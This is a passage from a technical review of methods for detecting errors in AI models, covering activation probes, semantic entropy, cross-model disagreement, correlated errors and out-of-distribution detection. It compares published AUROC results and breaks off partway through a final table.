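To build a probe, an engineer collects answers from the model, labels them right or wrong, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h. A simple linear probe then learns a weight for each number, w, and an offset, b:

probability that the answer is wrong = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation at runtime because the model has already computed the activations. Its main requirements are labels and access to the model's internals.

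Two designs, *SAPLMA* and *MIND*, do well in *OpenHalDet*. *SAPLMA* replaces the linear formula with a small neural network. *MIND* also uses a neural network, and combines the activations at the last token with their average over the answer.

Semantic entropy probes learn to predict semantic entropy rather than whether an answer is correct. They need repeated answers during training but no correctness labels, and at runtime they need only one answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) describes them as competitive with the sampling method but less accurate. Like that method, they miss errors the model makes consistently, because they are trained to treat these as safe.

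A detector can also use gradients, which measure how strongly each of the model's weights affects a prediction. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) trained a classifier on them and reached an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.86 on eleven open models.

### Marking invented details in a long answer

A probe can score every token as the model writes it. Obeso and colleagues used such a probe to mark invented entities (their term for names, dates, citations and similar details) in long answers. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, whereas a full claim may be clear only at the end of a sentence.

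They wrote prompts to elicit detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to label each entity in the answers as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. They counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated. They trained the main probes on about 25,000 samples, mostly long answers.

The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An error may cover only part of an entity, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". Training therefore penalizes the probe's errors on all tokens at first, and later only its error on the highest-scoring token in each entity. At test time, an entity's score is also its highest token score.

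A second version of the probe uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, so the researchers also tested a penalty for changes to the original next-token probabilities. With the penalty, the LoRA probe on Llama-3.1-8B kept an AUROC of 0.89 on long answers, and the model's outputs hardly changed.

The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, with LoRA probes trained under a weaker constraint. HealthBench and MATH were not part of the training data.

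| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes have a large advantage on long answers. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities in LongFact, the linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated ones and the LoRA probe 72%, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy was slightly better than the linear probe on MATH, and average token entropy was better on TriviaQA.

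The labels are a serious weakness. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If the labels on real answers were equally unreliable and the labeling errors were random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of at most about 0.82 against those labels, whatever the share of false entities.

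The probes scored higher than that, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. The labels may be more accurate on real answers than on planted errors. Or the probes may have learned to reproduce some of Claude's mistakes, since Claude labeled both the training and the test data. For example, an obscure but real name could be hard to confirm by web search and also produce activations typical of doubt. Part of the probes' measured performance would then come from predicting Claude's labeling mistakes.

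Because the method flags individual invented entities, it may also miss an answer that links two real people through an event that never happened.

### Sixteen methods on seventeen datasets

For most detection methods, the developers chose the models and questions used in the tests. Li, Fang and colleagues ran 16 methods on the same answers. Eight of their 17 datasets cover question answering. The others cover summaries, mathematics, scientific theorems, code, calls to software tools, multilingual reading and answers based on retrieved documents. GPT-4o-mini labeled every answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers left out the abstentions.

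The table gives the average AUROC over all 17 datasets for selected methods. The times are for up to 100 examples with the 3B model, averaged over four datasets, and include the time spent collecting the information each method needs.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 11 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 5 |
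| P(True) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 174 |
| SelfCheckGPT (text similarity) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 444 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 444 |
| CCS (probe trained without labels) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 19 |
| SAPLMA (probe trained with labels) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 5 |
| MIND (probe trained with labels) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 84 |

SAPLMA or MIND has the highest average for every model, but access to activations does not guarantee a high score. For Llama-3.2-3B, methods that use activations averaged 0.659, compared with 0.665 for those that use token probabilities and 0.661 for those that use only text. One of the activation methods, CCS, was among the weakest methods on every model. It looks for a direction in the activations that gives consistent answers to opposite statements, without learning from correctness labels.

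The best method also depends on the task. On code from Llama-3.2-3B, P(True) scored 0.77, SAPLMA 0.73 and MIND 0.66. On mathematics from Qwen3-14B, the average improbability of five sampled answers scored 0.83, higher than both probes. SAPLMA was strongest on tool calls, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 depending on the model. On summaries, no method scored above 0.70 for any model.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The HumanEval code test had only 33 answers, and SAPLMA's AUROC of 0.78 on Llama-3.2-3B had a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.94.

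The comparison also favors the trained probes. Li, Fang and colleagues trained the probes on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another 20%, while perplexity and P(True) used no labels. The results therefore show how well a probe can work when somebody has already labeled many answers to the same kind of question.

Two of the probes also differ from the methods they are named after. MIND originally created its own training labels, but here it learned from the benchmark's labels. The "semantic entropy probe", which scored between 0.62 and 0.78, also learned from right-or-wrong labels, according to the description of its training. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a probe trained to predict semantic entropy would perform.

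The researchers also set the direction of each score on the test set, which affects the weaker results. If a method gave higher values to right answers than to wrong ones, they could reverse its scores before computing the AUROC. No reported AUROC is below 0.5. A deployed monitor can't be corrected this way. An AUROC of 0.36, like semantic entropy's on some consistent errors, would become 0.64 after a reversal, even though the deployed monitor would favor the wrong answers.

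How well stated confidence detects errors may depend on model size. Li, Fang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets. On those datasets, stated confidence averaged 0.71 for the 70B model, 0.68 for the 8B Llama model and 0.61 for the 3B model. Perplexity averaged 0.72 and P(True) 0.74 for the 70B model, so stated confidence was no longer far behind. On TruthfulQA, the 70B model's stated confidence scored 0.73, higher than every method that used only text or token probabilities. Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but these results are a reason not to assume that findings from small models hold for large ones.

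### Why did semantic entropy do so badly?

An AUROC around 0.60 is far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024. Three studies tested semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from TriviaQA. The first is *The Illusion of Progress* by Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025).

| Study | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Obeso and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.91 |
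| Li, Fang and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The studies used different prompts and labeling rules, so the rows are not directly comparable, but within each row both scores were tested against the same labels. Semantic entropy scored slightly higher than perplexity in the first two studies and 0.20 lower in the third, which suggests that much of the poor result comes from how *OpenHalDet* computes semantic entropy.

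*OpenHalDet* uses five answers instead of ten, but this probably does not fully explain semantic entropy's score of 0.60 on Llama-3.1-8B, because SelfCheckGPT scored 0.72 with the same five answers. The researchers also replaced the usual entailment model because it did not run on their software. They did not compare the two models, so the effect of this change is unknown.

The weighting of the answers may matter more. Farquhar and colleagues correct for an answer's length, but *OpenHalDet* mentions only the log-probability of the whole sequence. If that is the sum over all tokens, one answer can outweigh the rest. Suppose two long answers have total log-probabilities of −20 and −30. The first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second, and the entropy is close to zero even if the answers contradict each other.

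This would fit the results on mathematics, where answers contain many steps and semantic entropy scored only 0.51 to 0.62. It would also fit the results of Villani and colleagues, who tested a version that weights answers by probability and one that only counts them. Counting was better in 15 of the 16 results they give for Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini.

Worked solutions are also hard to compare, because two correct ones may reach the same result by different steps, with neither text entailing the other. Farquhar and colleagues first split long answers into claims, but *OpenHalDet* does not.

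These problems do not fully explain semantic entropy's poor results. With GPT-4o-mini, Villani and colleagues found that perplexity beat both versions of semantic entropy on seven of eight question sets. On average, perplexity scored 0.67, against 0.62 for the counting version. *OpenHalDet* probably understates how well semantic entropy works on short factual answers, but it is no longer clear that semantic entropy outperforms scores that take much less compute.

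### When the labels are wrong

All these comparisons depend on knowing which answers are wrong. Many published tests use ROUGE-L to decide this, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a short reference answer. A common rule is to mark an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3.

The rule penalizes length. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer has n words including "Paris", the score is 2 ÷ (n + 1). "Paris" alone scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has six words and scores 0.29, so the rule marks it as wrong. When the reference is one word, the rule marks all answers of six or more words as wrong, even correct ones.

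Janiak and colleagues asked three people to judge 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed. ROUGE flagged 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, also flagged 96% of the wrong answers, and 74% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Both methods would probably agree with people more often on a random sample.

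The choice of labels can change which score appears best. These are average AUROCs for Mistral-7B on three question sets:

| Score | ROUGE labels | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore (spread of activations across samples) | 0.82 | 0.66 |

When the judge's labels replace ROUGE labels, the leading method changes from EigenScore to semantic entropy. The largest fall in AUROC was for perplexity on questions from Google searches, from 0.85 to 0.58. Janiak and colleagues describe this as a drop of 45.9% because they divide by the lower figure, but it is 31% of the original AUROC. The choice of labels mattered less for Llama-3.1-8B, and its average AUROCs for perplexity and semantic entropy rose slightly with the judge.

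If a labeling rule marks long answers as wrong, any score that rises with answer length will seem to detect errors. Janiak and colleagues report that simple statistics of answer length often match or beat semantic entropy. Villani and colleagues, who used a language model as the judge, found length less useful. Their entropy score beat it in 85% of 80 combinations of model and question set, with a reported difference of 0.085 in AUROC. A new method should at least beat answer length when tested on labels that do not depend on length.

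Language-model judges have their own problems. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares seven of them with human labels on 900 answers. It separates two criteria that benchmarks often confuse. One counts an answer as wrong if it contains anything that the reference does not support, and the other only if it contradicts the reference or states something false. A correct answer with a true extra detail is wrong only under the first criterion.

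The human annotators used the second criterion. When the prompt asked GPT-5.4 to apply the first, it labeled almost everything as hallucinated, including 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator considered right. With a prompt for the second criterion, it labeled 40 of those 147 as hallucinated and missed 17 wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed much less between the two prompts, but the prompt still needs to state the criterion even when the judge is stronger.

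Even with the better prompt, these two judges disagreed with the human labels on 11% to 19% of answers, depending on which model wrote the answers. Human annotators sometimes disagree with each other too. Small differences in AUROC between detection methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better, especially if nobody has checked the judge against human labels. In *OpenHalDet*, GPT-4o-mini also labels the code answers by comparing them with references, although running the code against tests would be more direct.

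### What users of closed models can measure

Users of a closed model who can't see its token probabilities or activations can still ask for its confidence or compare its answers to the same question. They can also estimate P(True) by asking the model several times whether its answer is correct and counting how often it says yes, but each check requires another model call.

Where providers do return token probabilities, perplexity is useful for detecting wrong answers but far from reliable. Villani and colleagues, who also tested three GPT-4.1 models, measured an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the question set. There is less evidence for newer models. Pawar and colleagues based their scores for GPT-5.4 on several answers to each question. Valjakka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 only as judges of other models' answers and gave them reference answers,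 which is easier than having them recognize their own mistakes without one.

A user can also have a second, open model read the closed model's answer and apply a probe to the open model's activations. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models and found that AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than with a probe on the model that wrote the text. Detection was harder when the text came from a larger model, possibly because the smaller model reading it lacked the knowledge to recognize true statements.

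## Does disagreement among several models catch errors that one model repeats?

When a monitor samples one language model ten times, all ten answers come from the same weights. If those weights encode a false fact, most or all of the answers will repeat it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times, using four-option, graduate-level science questions from GPQA. In 77% of the runs, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. A second model has different weights, so it may get such a question right, or at least make a different mistake. An ensemble therefore runs several models on the same input and treats their disagreement as an uncertainty score.

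### Deep ensembles and cheaper substitutes

The standard method comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train several copies of one network, five by default, on the same data. Each copy starts from different random weights and sees the training examples in a different order, which is enough to make the copies differ. At test time, the ensemble averages the copies' probabilities for each input. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

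The same researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Adding networks raised the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the right response to an image that belongs to no known class. But the networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. Starting from different random weights did not prevent this mistake, because all the networks had been trained only on digits.

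Deep ensembles take a lot of compute and memory. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out that each member needs its own training run, copy of the weights and pass over every input. Few organizations could afford to train a large language model five times, so researchers look for substitutes.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but runs it several times on each input. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing so at test time, so the repeated passes give different predictions, and their spread is the uncertainty score. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) derived the method as an approximation to averaging over many plausible networks. In the test with letters, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout confidently classified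 some of them as digits, and that their ensembles did so much less.

An engineer can build an ensemble of language models by training several small adapters, such as sets of LoRA matrices, on one base model. The members share nearly all their weights, which saves memory. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA ensembles improve calibration but still add a lot of computation. It also warns that near-identical models, such as noisy copies of one network, can agree even when they are wrong. The same problem probably affects adapters and dropout, because every member inherits whatever false facts the base model learned.

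### The part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement

When several models each assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers, the entropy of their averaged prediction equals the average of their individual entropies plus a term for their disagreement. This term is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It measures how much an observer would learn about the predicted answer by finding out which model made the prediction.

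Here are three cases with two members and a yes-or-no question, in nats:

| Probability of "yes" from each member | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two cases have the same averaged prediction but different mutual information. If the right answer in the third case is "no", the members are all confidently wrong, and none of the three numbers indicates the error.

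### Could one larger model replace the ensemble?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argued that an ensemble offers nothing that a larger single network cannot. In one experiment, they compared the average of four small image classifiers with one wider network that had the same Brier score. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small classifier. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81, so the wider network mostly helped with the same images as the ensemble.

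They also found that disagreement largely tracked the members' own uncertainty. Among images with the same average uncertainty across members, the members disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. If that held everywhere, disagreement would give a monitor little information beyond one model's probabilities.

Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since a single model that performs as well is not always easy to train. Their result is also narrower than the title suggests. All the members of an ensemble learned from the same images, even in the mixed ensembles that combined different designs. Language models from different companies differ in data and training as well as design, so their disagreement could provide information that no single model provides.

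### Comparing answers from different language models

Free text has no fixed set of answers, so Hamidieh and colleagues replace entropy with similarity in meaning. They compute two quantities for the model they are monitoring:

inconsistency = 1 − average similarity among its own answers

disagreement = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity to other models' answers

The total score is the sum of inconsistency and disagreement, which simplifies to one minus the average similarity to other models' answers. If a model always gives the same answer, and that answer's average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.4, its inconsistency is 0, but its disagreement and total score are both 0.6.

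The experiments covered ten tasks and five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. The total score had a higher average AUROC than inconsistency alone on every task, with the largest gain, 0.15, on HotpotQA. For monitoring Mistral-7B, the total score had an average AUROC of 0.72, against 0.64 for the best of the other methods, which included perplexity and semantic entropy.

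Even among the 5% of answers with the lowest inconsistency, wrong answers had clearly higher disagreement than right ones, so comparing models does catch some of the errors that one model repeats. This also counts against applying the conclusion of Abe and colleagues to language models, since disagreement was informative where the model's own answers showed no uncertainty.

Larger models gave mixed results. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

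The benefit to a user who discards doubtful answers is also smaller than the AUROC gains suggest. When the most uncertain 20% of answers were dropped, accuracy on HotpotQA was 69.2% with the total score and 66.2% with inconsistency alone. It was 70.2% and 69.0% on TriviaQA, but on TruthfulQA the total score did worse, at 73.0% against 75.0%. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak TruthfulQA results to questions with several acceptable answers, on which models disagree even when they are right. Another possible reason is that the questions target common misconceptions, which different models may well share.

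### A second model that only reads the answer

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a method that needs less compute than sampling from five models. A second model processes the first model's answer without generating any text. The score is the second model's perplexity on that answer, which is high when the second model assigns the words low probability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, this score's AUROC averaged 0.73 over 15 pairs of small open models, compared with 0.61 for the first model's perplexity on its own answer.

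The table compares several scores, using only pairs of models in which the second was more accurate by more than five percentage points. The TriviaQA questions came without supporting passages.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's perplexity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 | read the answer once |
| Second model's P(True) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | read the answer once |
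| Second model gives a different answer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 | write one answer |
| First model's semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | write ten answers and compare them |

Having the second model solve the problem itself works very well on GSM8K, but this result overstates how useful the method is. In one pair, the second model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 90% of the problems, while the first, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved 24%. When the models in such a pair disagree, the weaker one is nearly always wrong, and anyone who already has the stronger model's answer could simply use it. The perplexity score doesn't have this drawback because the stronger model has to write an answer only when the score is high.

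Results for models of similar size varied widely. When Qwen2.5-7B read OLMo-3-7B's answers on MMLU, the AUROC was 0.90, although OLMo's own token entropy was no better than guessing. When Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA, where the two models' accuracy differed by one percentage point, the AUROC was only 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy on the same answers. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the second model fails as a check when it shares the first model's knowledge gaps.

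### How often do two models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option. On HELM, which covers 71 models and has four options per question, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which covers 349 models and mostly has ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

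Correlated errors make a disagreement monitor much less effective. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and an alarm sounds whenever their answers differ. If their errors are independent, both models will be wrong on 40 questions and will give the same wrong answer by chance on about 13 of them. The monitor will miss those 13 errors, and about 2% of the answers without an alarm will be wrong. If instead both models are wrong on 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the monitor will miss 60 errors. About 8% of the answers without an alarm will then be wrong, which is still lower than the 20% error rate of either model alone.

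Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base design agreed on errors more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. This makes disagreement less useful for monitoring, because people mostly want to use accurate models. But errors in the answer key could explain part of the pattern. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and accurate models would do this most often.

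Some evidence suggests that commercial models share errors. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT-4.1 and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than their overall answer patterns would predict.

### Does a larger panel help?

Adding more models runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of models and r the average correlation:

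effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, no number of models could provide more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters would have been right in more than 99.9% of such cases. Unanimity is still a useful signal for a monitor, although Kohli treats this gap as a failure of the panel. The majority vote was right on only 72% of all items, so answering only when the panel is unanimous cuts the error rate from 28% to 9%, but the panel was unanimous on just 32% of the items. A user who needs an error rate of 1% cannot get it from unanimity on this task.

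Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group of models fails together. Suppose three models are all wrong on 25% of the questions, and the remaining questions are split equally into three sets, with a different model wrong alone on each set. Each model is wrong on half the questions, and any two are both wrong on 25%, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong together on 25%, twice the 12.5% that full independence would give.

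Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap in practice with 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 5.2% of the mathematics problems tested, every model was wrong, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed figure is imprecise because only 17 problems fell into this group. A system that has to choose one of the models' answers will fail on these problems, but a monitor can still detect an error if the wrong answers differ.

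### Choosing a second model

A natural response is to choose a second model from another family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged whether fixed claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is:

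p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both models so that each accepts only 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

In the experiment, mixing families helped even less. The researchers mostly read the models' judgments with probes on their activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because some models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing a particular pair on labeled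 examples is far more informative than checking who made the models. On average, the second model's probe disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

### Finding errors on which models agree

A check for logical consistency can detect some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give each model two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. On the models' text outputs, corrected for their tendency to say yes, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It cannot detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

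Activations can help catch the errors that both models share. Among claims that both models' probes accepted, a score based on the probes' confidence separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.77. A classifier trained to find shared errors reached 0.82 with the other type of probe, but both approaches fell to about 0.65 on datasets not used in training. The classifier did just as well when it used only the better of the two models' activations. Once two models agree on a false claim, the remaining evidence of the error seems to lie within each model separately, and comparing their activations adds almost nothing.

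## Does an unfamiliar input mean that a failure is coming?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to measure how much an input differs from the training data. People use these detectors as failure monitors because a model seems more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

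### Four ways to score an input

An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, z. Its last layer converts the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(f_k) ÷ Σ exp(f_i)

Each of the four scores below rises as the input looks less familiar. An engineer can set the alarm threshold using only familiar inputs, for example so that 95% of them score below it.

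Hendrycks and Gimpel used the probability of the likeliest class:

softmax score = 1 − max p(class k)

This score is computed from the classifier's output alone. It relies on the classifier spreading its probability over several classes when an input is unfamiliar, which classifiers often fail to do. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because confidence on real digits was usually higher.

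Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they hide how large the logits are. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 4, −4 and −5, with more than 99.9% on one class. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the size:

energy = −log Σ exp(f_i)

The energy is about −10 for the first set of logits and −4 for the second, so the second input looks less familiar. The score needs only the logits, and it assumes that familiar inputs produce larger ones, as they tend to after training. Liu, Owens and colleagues tested it on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the softmax score accepted 51% of unfamiliar images and the energy score accepted 33%.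 The AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and energy had the lower AUROC on two of the six sets of unfamiliar images.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead measured how far an input's features lie from the nearest class:

Mahalanobis score = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

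Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how features vary around those averages. Its inverse makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training examples vary a lot. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 10 in another, uncorrelated direction, a displacement of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. It needs labeled training examples to estimate the averages and the covariance.

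Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested real features and found that they did not form Gaussian clouds. Their own score drops this assumption. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example:

nearest-neighbor score = ‖z − z_(k)‖

The detector used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. It assumes only that unfamiliar inputs land far from the training examples. It has to store the features of the training set, but it does not need the labels.

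Sun and colleagues compared all four scores on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The AUROC here measures how well each score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, not failures from successes.

| Score | House numbers | Photographs of places | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Energy | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

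The Mahalanobis score was the best on house numbers and by far the worst on places, so an engineer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive can't be sure of choosing the right score.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a detector that recognized every unfamiliar input could be a poor failure monitor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, and the model errs on 30 of those and on 45 of the other 900. A perfect OOD detector flags exactly those 100 inputs, so it catches 30 of the 75 errors and raises 70 false alarms. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting OOD inputs but only 0.66 for detecting errors. Refusing to answer the flagged inputs lowers the error rate on answered inputs from 7.5% to 5%, but it also withholds 70 correct answers from the user.

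If the OOD inputs instead belong to classes the model doesn't have, such as airplanes shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, the model errs on all 100. Every alarm then correctly signals an error, but the detector still misses the 45 errors on familiar inputs.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's "scope" as the inputs on which the model is right. It argues that a monitor should flag inputs outside the scope, whether or not they resemble the training data. Two models trained on the same images can have different scopes.

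They also argue that the boundary of "out of distribution" is often arbitrary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80% at a factor of two, 55% at a factor of three and 38% at a factor of four. There is no clear brightness at which the images become unfamiliar. If a monitor raised an alarm on every image at a factor of two, four out of five alarms would be false because the classifier still labels 80% of the images correctly.

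Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 combinations of familiar and OOD images, with two networks for each. Some OOD images showed new classes, some were brightened, blurred or pixelated, and some were adversarial, meaning that someone had altered them almost imperceptibly to cause errors. With new classes, every alarm flagged an error, but in more than half of the tests the detector missed over 7% of the errors. With the other two kinds of OOD image, it usually missed a larger share, and many of its alarms were false.

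The share of errors that an OOD detector catches depends heavily on how common new classes are. Suppose a classifier that errs on 6.3% of familiar images is tested on 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of new classes. A perfect OOD detector would catch 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only one image in 100 belonged to a new class, the same detector would catch about 14% of the errors, because most of them would be on familiar images.

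Tests of OOD detection can also favor a monitor that is worse at catching errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors and found that they ranked differently when the task was to detect errors instead of OOD images. One of them, Outside-the-Box, raises an alarm when an input's features leave the range found in training. It caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in this way on OOD images. When they fitted it only to training images that the classifier had got right, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that flagged real errors stayed at about 68%.

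Researchers working on camera-based aircraft landing have taken up this distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes OOD detection as at best "a rough proxy" for a model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term "out-of-model-scope" in a different sense, applying it to an input when the model's internal representation lacks the features its predictions normally depend on. A camera image can look normal and lead to a confident prediction even when those features are missing, so a monitor that checks for them could catch failures that neither the image nor the output would reveal.

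### OOD scores tested on real failures

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compares how well OOD scores and ordinary confidence scores detect a classifier's failures. Its main measure is selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, where lower is better. The table gives results for a pretrained image network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

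| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 1.4% | 2.1% |
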